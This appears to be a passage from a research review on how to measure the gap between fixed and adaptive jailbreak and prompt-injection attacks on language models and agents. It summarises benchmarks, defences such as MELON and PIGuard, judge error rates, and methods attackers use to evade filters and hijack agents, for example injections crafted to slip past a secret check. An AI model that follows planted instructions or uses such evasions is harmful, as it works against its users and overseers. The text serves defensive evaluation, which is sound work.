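Nearly all of this drop came from the scenario in which the target extracts tasks from meeting minutes, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the paper-review scenario. A target with memory may recognise repeated attempts as an attack, but on this evidence the benefit depends heavily on the task.

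The attacker's instructions also made a large difference. The figures above come from an attacker told that each round would be a new session. When its instructions correctly described a continuing conversation, it won only 8 of 54 battles against the target with memory. The success rate was probably lower because the new instructions also led the attacker to choose a different approach.

### How far the attacker determines the result

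The attacking model mattered about as much as the target in the 945 battles. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team wrote its own program around the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. With the same cap of ten rounds, the best attack program's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the worst's. An adaptive success rate therefore partly measures the attacker, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker made poor use of what it saw.

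Against each target, the three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but here again the number of attempts also changed. The three had 315 battles against each target, compared with 105 for the best attacker. Showing that variety caused the increase would require 315 battles for the best attacker too.

The same caution applies to comparisons between targets. Each scenario and pair of models had only five battles, and no wins in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The difference between Opus (7.9%) and GPT-5.4 (9.5%) could easily be chance. Some larger differences held up in repeat tests. Opus gave away the password in 9 of the first 15 battles and 30 of 60 later ones. Gemini accepted the bad paper in 8 of the first 15 and 26 of 60 later ones, while the other two models together accepted it once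 in 120 later battles.

Another experiment tested a defence, an added paragraph instructing the target to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. Across six scenarios, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 battles to none, but the defence made no difference in the password scenario. No attacker knew about the paragraph, so the experiment did not measure the effect of that knowledge.

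### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. This depends on the goals, the definition of success and the rule for turning several attempts into one result. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate must measure its quantity accurately. For example, the requests must be harmful, and the judge must correctly identify harmful answers.

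Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. On Llama 2-13B, the reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation was counted as successful if any of 392 replies to a request succeeded, while GCG was given only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time. GCG produced 500 versions of each prompt during its search, so a fairer comparison could have tested 392 of them.

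Comparing one fixed message with 15 adaptive rounds to measure the effect of feedback is incoherent in the same way. The comparison can still measure other things, such as how much a single-message test underestimates the risk from a persistent attacker.

The second condition can fail even when both attackers face the same judge. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a),$$

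where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first target, the measured rate is 46%. With 90% and 30% on the second, it is 60%. The same thing can happen between a fixed and an adaptive attacker, because their prompts tend to draw out different kinds of reply.

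### Judge errors grow with the number of attempts

As in the earlier example of a judge with a 5% error rate, a false success becomes more likely with every attempt. If the judge wrongly passes a share *f* of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a target that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 39% of goals with 50 attempts per goal and 63% with 100. Real errors tend to cluster, since a judge misled by one reply will often be misled by similar ones. The false successes then fall on fewer goals, for the same reason that uneven difficulty lowers ASR@*k*.

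*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test judges on replies produced by real attacks. It covered five attack methods, four target models and 100 requests from HarmBench. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than chance. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement between them does not guarantee a correct verdict.

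The judge's errors most distorted the results for best-of-N attacks, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This correction is rough when the judge has flagged several replies for the same goal, since only one of them needs to be genuine. The paper's remedy is to continue the search until the judge has flagged several replies. If each flagged reply independently has a 20% chance of being genuine, the probability that the target failed is 20% after one flagged reply and 89% after ten.

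A judge's false positives accumulate with every attempt, so they inflate the measured effect of extra attempts. Giving both attackers the same number of attempts removes much of this inflation from the estimate of feedback's effect, provided the judge errs equally often on the replies each attacker gets. That may not hold if the adaptive attacker sees the judge's score, because it can then learn to elicit replies that mislead the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one sign of this in tests of two versions of GCG against Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a judge called JailJudge scored 0.64 at separating harmful from harmless replies to ordinary GCG, but 0.48 for a version that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Using one judge to guide the attack and another to score it reduces the risk, unless the two share the same weaknesses.

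Strict checks can undercount successful attacks. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in their 945 battles with their main checks and 152 with a broader search for forbidden text. In the 45 battles of a scenario about confidential assessments of suppliers, the main checks found no successes and the broader search found 24. Some of the additional cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader count can't be taken as correct either. Rescoring old transcripts also can't fully show what the results would have been with a different check, because the check determines when a battle ends and what the attacker learns from each round.

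### Rankings that depend on the budget and the judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three small models and found that changing the number of replies each attack received could reverse their ranking. On Vicuna, an adaptive attack, which repeatedly rewrites a request using feedback, succeeded on 64% of goals when it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception, a fixed template, succeeded on 32% with one reply per goal. When both were limited to five replies per goal, the adaptive attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

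This does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two attacks use different kinds of prompt. The change also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five. An adaptive attack that begins badly may benefit more from a fresh start than from another round, so the arrangement of the attempts matters as well as their number.

The choice of judge made an even larger difference. Translating requests into less widely used languages was the most successful attack when judged by a search for refusal phrases (96.0%) and the least successful when judged by a language model (2.7%). In 31 of 50 cases examined by hand, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The full experiment was run only once, and the language model that judged the replies also helped run two of the attacks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that these reversals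 are large.

Some papers try to equalise the budgets. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows multi-turn attacks one conversation of up to five turns per goal, and PAIR up to five separate queries. This roughly equalises the number of calls to the target but doesn't account for other resources, such as calls to the attacking model.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five conversational attacks on 159 HarmBench goals under two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller budget allowed ten exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. The paper also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

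| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the last column. Foot-in-the-Door lost little of its apparent success to the smaller budget and most of it to the stricter judging, whereas ActorBreaker lost more to the smaller budget. These attacks all react to the target in some way, so cutting the budget from 50 exchanges to ten reduces both the number of attempts and the number of replies they can learn from. The effect of the cut therefore can't be attributed to fewer attempts alone.

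The experiments provide some indirect evidence about feedback. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each new message after reading the conversation so far. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance and revise them when a turn goes badly. With ten exchanges and three judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming were the top two on all four target models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only the part of Crescendo that writes its messages, success rates fell substantially. Reading the conversation is a plausible reason for the difference, but the replacements also had different instructions and examples.

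Even an adaptive attack can benefit from blind repetition. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo up to 15 times per goal with the same general strategy, relying on randomness to vary the conversations. X-Teaming used a new strategy from a prepared list for each run. Crescendo had most of its successes in the first few runs, but X-Teaming had broken a similar share of goals by the end. Both attacks used feedback within each conversation, but a new run did not build on the replies from earlier ones. The increase in successes across runs therefore came from extra attempts, in addition to whatever feedback contributed within each conversation.

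## How large is the gap for jailbreaks?

Across published tests, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks ranges from below zero to more than 90 percentage points. The largest gaps are for defences that their designers had tested mainly against known attacks. The adaptive attacker in these tests usually had many more attempts than the fixed one and sometimes knew how the defence worked, so feedback may explain only part of the gap.

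### The loop that automated attacks share

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more inputs, scores the target's response to each, selects the most promising inputs, and updates its candidates or its own method before the next round.

PAIR, TAP and GCG all fit this description. In PAIR, the attacking model receives the target's reply and a judge's score before it rewrites its prompt. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacking model writes several revisions at once, and the program drops the weak ones and continues from the best. GCG adds a suffix to a request, tries replacing single tokens in that suffix, scores each replacement by how likely it makes the target to begin a compliant answer, and keeps the best.

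Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The *gradient* attacker was GCG, which needs access to the target's internals. The *reinforcement-learning* attacker was a model without safety training. In each session it had five rounds to improve an attack, and it received the target's output and a score after every round. It ran 32 sessions per test case, while training adjusted its weights towards attacks that scored well. The *search* attacker kept a pool of past attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new ones at a time using some of the earlier attempts and their results. The *human* attackers read the target's output and rewrote their text by hand.

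How much an attacker can learn depends on the score it receives. Nasr and colleagues note that a search becomes close to random when its only feedback is pass or fail, which agrees with the earlier argument that such feedback gives no advantage on a single goal. They therefore also gave their search attacker the target's written output and a mark from 1 to 10 from another model. A score can also be misleading. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions, but this revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

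### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues presented their paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. In the October 2025 preprint, they tested twelve defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that is meant to be kept secret from the attacker.

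The search attacker attacked seven of these defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The fixed attack was a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded, for two of the four models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
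|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The gap is 70 points or more even without a defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never succeeded, so a tester who used only the template could not have told whether any of the defences helped. Some appeared to help against the search. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though search results vary a lot between runs and Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

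The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time with the search, up from a reported 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench goals and the GCG attack on 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded on every HarmBench goal against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the attacker evaded its check and got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as for a model with no defence.

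Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injection in that text cannot change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios regardless of what the attacker learned. These designs suit only some tasks, because many others require a plan that depends on what the agent reads.

### Attempts, feedback and knowledge in these results

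The fixed attack had one attempt and the search had up to 800, so the gaps in the table reflect both extra attempts and learning from feedback. The number of queries roughly indicates how much the search could have learned. On Gemini with no defence, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 queries. Each batch contained eight new candidates, so many of these searches must have succeeded after little or no feedback. An attacker that learned nothing from feedback but had a 5% chance on every attempt would also have an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

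On GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, the median number of queries needed for a successful attack was 110. That is enough for more than a dozen rounds of revision, but a blind attacker with a 0.6% chance of success per attempt would have about the same median. Only a blind search with the same budget could show whether revision helped or repeated attempts were enough. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent searches to do better than one long one.

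They did measure how much it helps an attacker to know the design of one defence, MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's request and once with an instruction to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to an injection, because a request for a summary gives no reason to act. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search that used no information about the second run succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because it found by chance some injections that the agent followed only in the first run. A search that used information about the design succeeded in 95%. It soon found injections that told the agent to ignore them when writing a summary.

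The knowledge effect was thus 19 points on this model. It would probably differ for other defences, since MELON depends unusually heavily on a secret. The reinforcement-learning results also reflect some knowledge of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues gave that attacker the methods section of each defence's paper.

In their preprint, Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, as is usual in security research, and test whether each defence can withstand it, not how hard the defence is to break. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. These choices suit a test of a claim that a defence is secure, since one successful attack disproves it. They are less suitable for estimating what an attacker with an hour or a small budget would achieve. A defence that makes attacks ten times as expensive can still show a 95% attack success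 rate.

### More than 500 human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and learned whether their attacks had succeeded. Nobody told them which defences were in use, or whether there were any.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the competition shared with the search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the search ran once.

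The gap is smaller when the search is compared with individual people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. Even this comparison is loose, because people spent different amounts of effort on each scenario.

The results of the same competition also look very different when the ASR is calculated per submission. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models in that challenge, although participants eventually won every challenge. For some models, the rate was higher with a defence than without. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and 29% against no defence. Prizes went to the shortest successful text, so people who had already won kept sending shorter versions, and each success added to the rate.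 The higher rate therefore does not show that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack.

### A defence that a trained attacker failed to break

Some defences have done better against adaptive attackers. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested two defences on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both defences train a model to treat a disguised request like a plain one.

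Activation consistency training (ACT) acts on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version of it. The two texts have different wording, but both end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, that mark the start of the model's turn. ACT minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_{\theta}(p_{\text{disguised}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{original}}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\right\rVert^{2}.$$

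Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for the shared token $t$, $\theta$ marks the model in training, and "original" marks an unchanged copy. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists. As this distance shrinks, the disguised request puts the model in nearly the same internal state as the plain request, which the model usually refuses. The alternative, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to give the disguised request the answer that the original model gave to the plain one.

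The fixed test used prepared jailbreaks. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each version of each model. At test time, the attacker had eight sessions of five rounds for each goal, and within each session it read the target's earlier replies and their scores. A goal counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeded.

| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, adaptive | ACT, fixed | ACT, adaptive | BCT, fixed | BCT, adaptive |
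|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% | 18.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 2.4% | 14% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 11.2% | 33% | 14.3% | 57% |

Without a defence, the gap ranges from 14 points on Gemma to 82 on GPT-OSS-20B. The adaptive success rates are all high, so most of this variation comes from the fixed attacks. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B are only six points apart under the adaptive attacker, although GPT-OSS-20B looks far safer under the fixed attacks.

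Extra attempts alone could account for the gap on GPT-OSS-20B. If each of 40 independent attempts had a 12.2% chance of success on every goal, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. That figure would be lower if some goals were harder than others, but by how much is unknown because nobody ran a blind attacker with 40 attempts.

The low rates after training are encouraging, though a stronger attacker might raise them. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the adaptive attacker broke 36% of goals in 40 attempts each, while the prepared jailbreaks had succeeded on 51%. An attacker could have sent the prepared jailbreaks, so 36% understates what was possible. The same may be true of the 1% for GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, where the prepared jailbreaks reached 4.5%, although that difference could be chance. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 goals, and it broke none of them on four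 of the five models with ACT, so it may have had too few successes to learn from.

ACT also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on a general knowledge test from 83% to 75%. BCT, which did equally well against the adaptive attacker on that model, lowered it to 81%. Someone who can edit the model's activations can largely undo ACT. Shah and colleagues found a single direction that ACT had added to Qwen3-8B's activations, and after they subtracted enough of it, the model complied with most jailbreaks again.

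The prompt injection experiments give clearer evidence that the trained attacker's advantage came from more than extra attempts. The attacker had to make the model begin its answer with a set word, and it wrote eight versions of the injection for each test case. On Qwen3-8B with ACT, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once in 5.5% of cases, but the trained attacker succeeded in 59%. On Gemma with ACT, fixed injections succeeded 2% of the time, which would give 15% over eight attempts, while the trained attacker reached at least 96%. The attacker had learned from about 19,000 replies by the defended model during training, so much of its advantage probably came from feedback before the measured attack began.

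The two tests also gave opposite rankings of the defences. On GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed injections from the same benchmark succeeded 28% of the time with BCT and 39% with ACT, while the trained attacker succeeded 57% of the time with BCT and 37% with ACT.

### An adaptive attack with the wrong score

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which adapting made an attack less successful. GuardrailAgent is a filter around a model. It first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and blocks close matches. It then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of attack methods from 30 research papers. Finally, it compares the model's reply with replies to earlier successful jailbreaks.

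Chang and colleagues took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training, and had another model replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. After each round, a program measured how closely the prompt still resembled the known jailbreaks. The rewriting stopped when the similarity fell below the filter's threshold.

| Result | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
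|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks on the prompt | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Produced a harmful answer | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The static-to-adaptive gap here is −3.5 points. The attacker was adaptive, but its score measured only similarity to known jailbreaks. The score did not reflect whether a prompt passed the second check or got a harmful answer, so the attacker had no feedback when a change of wording spoiled the jailbreak. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms removed features that had made the prompts effective.

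An attacker who wanted harmful answers would have kept any original prompt that worked. Trying both versions of every prompt would have succeeded on at least 4.9% and at most 6.3% of prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how GuardrailAgent would fare against an attacker who saw the final answers and targeted the whole system.

Chang and colleagues also tested adding instructions to the end of each prompt to confuse the filter. They call this attacker adaptive too, but the five kinds of instruction were fixed in advance. The strongest raised the share of prompts that passed the input checks from 6.9% to 14.1%. Some of the original prompts came from PAIR, TAP and GCG, which had adapted them to the bare model. GuardrailAgent stopped 70% to 77% of the PAIR prompts, depending on the model, but these were replays, since PAIR had generated them without feedback from the filter.

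### Thirty attacks under the same conditions

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They rebuilt 30 published attacks from their papers and code and ran them on ten models, using the same AdvBench goals and the same judge, GPT-4o. In the original papers' settings, the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 0.26 percentage points on average.

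Six of the attacks adapt, using the target's replies to revise their prompts. Their average success rate across the ten models was 60%, the highest of any group. On GPT-4 they averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for five attacks that send independent variants of a prompt. On GPT-5.1 the independent variants did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for the adaptive attacks. TAP, an adaptive attack, never succeeded on GPT-5.1.

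Fang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps only when a model's refusals contain useful information or small changes to a prompt can gradually lead to success. That fits the theory, but the result for GPT-5.1 depends heavily on one method. Two versions of the JAIL-CON attack succeeded on 94% and 90% of goals. If the figure for attacks that send independent variants is a simple average, the other three in that group averaged about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use replies. Prompt style also differed between the groups, and each attack kept the budget from its own paper. The experiment shows that a well-chosen blind attack can beat several adaptive ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

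### Do leading deployed models show the same gap?

In 2024, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reported a 100% success rate on many models, including GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack made random changes to the end of a prompt and kept those that raised the probability of the target's reply beginning with a word such as "Sure". Claude models did not provide these probabilities, but the paper still reported 100% on them, using a prompt transferred from another model or a prewritten opening for the model's reply.

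Some developers have since made their models much harder to jailbreak. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four flagship models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They combined 67 techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them assembled at random and 500 by experts. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

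| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These are all open-loop attacks, including the ones that send a prepared second message. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's response, leaving them for later versions of the standard. The cost estimates therefore apply to an attacker who tries random combinations until one works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, calls the figures optimistic for this reason and says a skilled attacker who learns from what works could probably find many more jailbreaks.

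Skill can make an open-loop attack much more effective, as the results for Grok and Gemini show. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert ones. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. The experts mostly left out techniques that rarely help and combined those that often do, without tailoring their attacks to any one model. The models and subjects that were weakest against random attacks were also weakest against expert ones, so here testing with random attacks gave the right ranking but greatly understated the danger.

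Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks suggests that such jailbreaks make up less than about 0.4% of the attacks that can be built this way, but it gives no such limit for an adaptive attacker. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no failures in FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks. The size of the gap for this model is still unknown, because a success rate can't be calculated from a single success without a count of attempts.

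Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for newer models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, collects adaptive attacks through public competitions and draws on them for its private benchmarks. The tracker's misuse figures for November 2026, shown below, are the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
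| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker who made 50 independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though uneven difficulty would lower this.

In Gray Swan's own competition that month, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. Although participants could adapt to the replies, the overall rate per message was as low as in many fixed tests. A rate per message also counts every failed attempt before a success, so the similar rates don't mean that fixed and adaptive attackers are equally effective.

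The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has measured how long its experts take to jailbreak them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies (2025) reports that the institute had broken every system it tested, so the ASR with no time limit would be 100% for all of them. The time required varied widely, and for some models it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

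The time needed for a jailbreak also varied by subject. For one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Davies attributes the difference to developers investing in protections against a few kinds of misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

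## How large is the gap when agents are attacked through what they read?

Prompt injections reach an agent through what it reads. Nasr and colleagues measured gaps of up to 94 percentage points between fixed and adaptive versions of these attacks. Other published tests have found gaps between 7 and 70 points. None of them gave a fixed and an adaptive attacker the same cases and the same number of attempts, so each figure combines the effect of feedback with the effect of those differences.

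### A test case in AgentDojo

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. Every test case combines a user task with an injection task. For example, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the benchmark adds an instruction to that file to send money to the attacker. When the agent has finished, a program counts the attack as successful if the agent made the transfer, whatever the agent told the user. A separate check shows whether the agent paid the bill.

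The environment changes as the agent works, because each action affects what the tools return next. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe an agent in roughly this way:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,\; t_u,\; a_{<t},\; o_{<t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $\pi$ is its policy, $s$ is the developer's standing instruction and $t_u$ is the user's task. The earlier actions are $a_{<t}$, and $o_{<t}$ is everything the tools have returned so far. The agent therefore reacts to its environment. AgentDojo's built-in attacks are open-loop, meaning they fix the wording of the planted text before the first step and do not change it in response to the agent's actions.

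An adaptive attacker watches a complete run, revises the planted text and tries again. This is harder with a planted email than in a chat, because the attacker usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it. But the attacker may be able to run the same agent on a private account and revise the text there before planting it, so the victim's agent receives a fixed text that the attacker developed adaptively.

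### New attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports how well such attacks worked in tests on one agent. The agent used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and then tried them on the remaining ones. The strongest built-in attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack did so in 81%.

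AgentDojo tries each attack once per case, so extra attempts on the test cases do not explain the 70-point difference. The difference reflects the combined effects of the feedback testers got while developing their attacks, the number of drafts they tried, and whatever they knew about the model. A control group that wrote equally many new attacks without seeing any results would separate the effect of feedback from the other effects. The attacks' novelty may also have helped, since this version of the model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor did.

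The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers had developed them only on office tasks. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the environment a victim's agent works in.

In its other experiment, CAISI tested the effect of repetition alone. The testers took five injection tasks and repeated each attack 25 times without changing it. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. This 23-point increase comes only from randomness in the agent's behaviour. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, 25 independent attempts would almost always produce a success, so some of the attacks must have had little or no chance of succeeding even over 25 attempts.

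The average also combined harms of very different sizes. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. That attack succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage. Downloading and running a malicious program was dangerous and often succeeded.

### Seven defences and two sets of cases

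He and colleagues tested five fixed and six adaptive attacks against seven defences, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the adaptive attacks search for better wordings and three train an attacking model, with budgets of up to 260 queries per case. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each type. Averaged over the seven defences, the success rate on Qwen was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama the gap was 11.5 points.

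The table gives the share of cases in which the best attack of each type succeeded on Qwen.

| Defence | Best fixed attack (420 cases) | Best adaptive attack (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

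The fixed-attack column covers 420 cases, and the adaptive column covers only 40 of them. Adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on the full set, so He and colleagues chose cases in which at least one of six other fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended model. The five fixed attacks in the table would probably also have done better on these easier cases, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the selection. Running those five attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap the selection explains.

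Because of how the cases were selected, trying the six other fixed attacks in turn on the undefended model would have succeeded in all 40. The best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of them on Qwen and 35% on Llama, so the adaptive attackers fell well short of what was possible. This shortfall makes the measured gap too small, while the choice of cases probably makes it too large, and the net effect is unknown.

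Comparing each defense with the undefended model on the same cases avoids much of this problem. Under fixed attacks, PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, reduced the highest attack success rate on Qwen from 46.2% to 5.7%, a cut of 88%. Under adaptive attacks, it reduced the rate from 57.5% to 50.0%, a cut of 13%. This smaller drop amounts to three cases out of 40, which could easily be chance. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, kept more of its benefit, with a cut of 90% under fixed attacks and 57% under adaptive ones.

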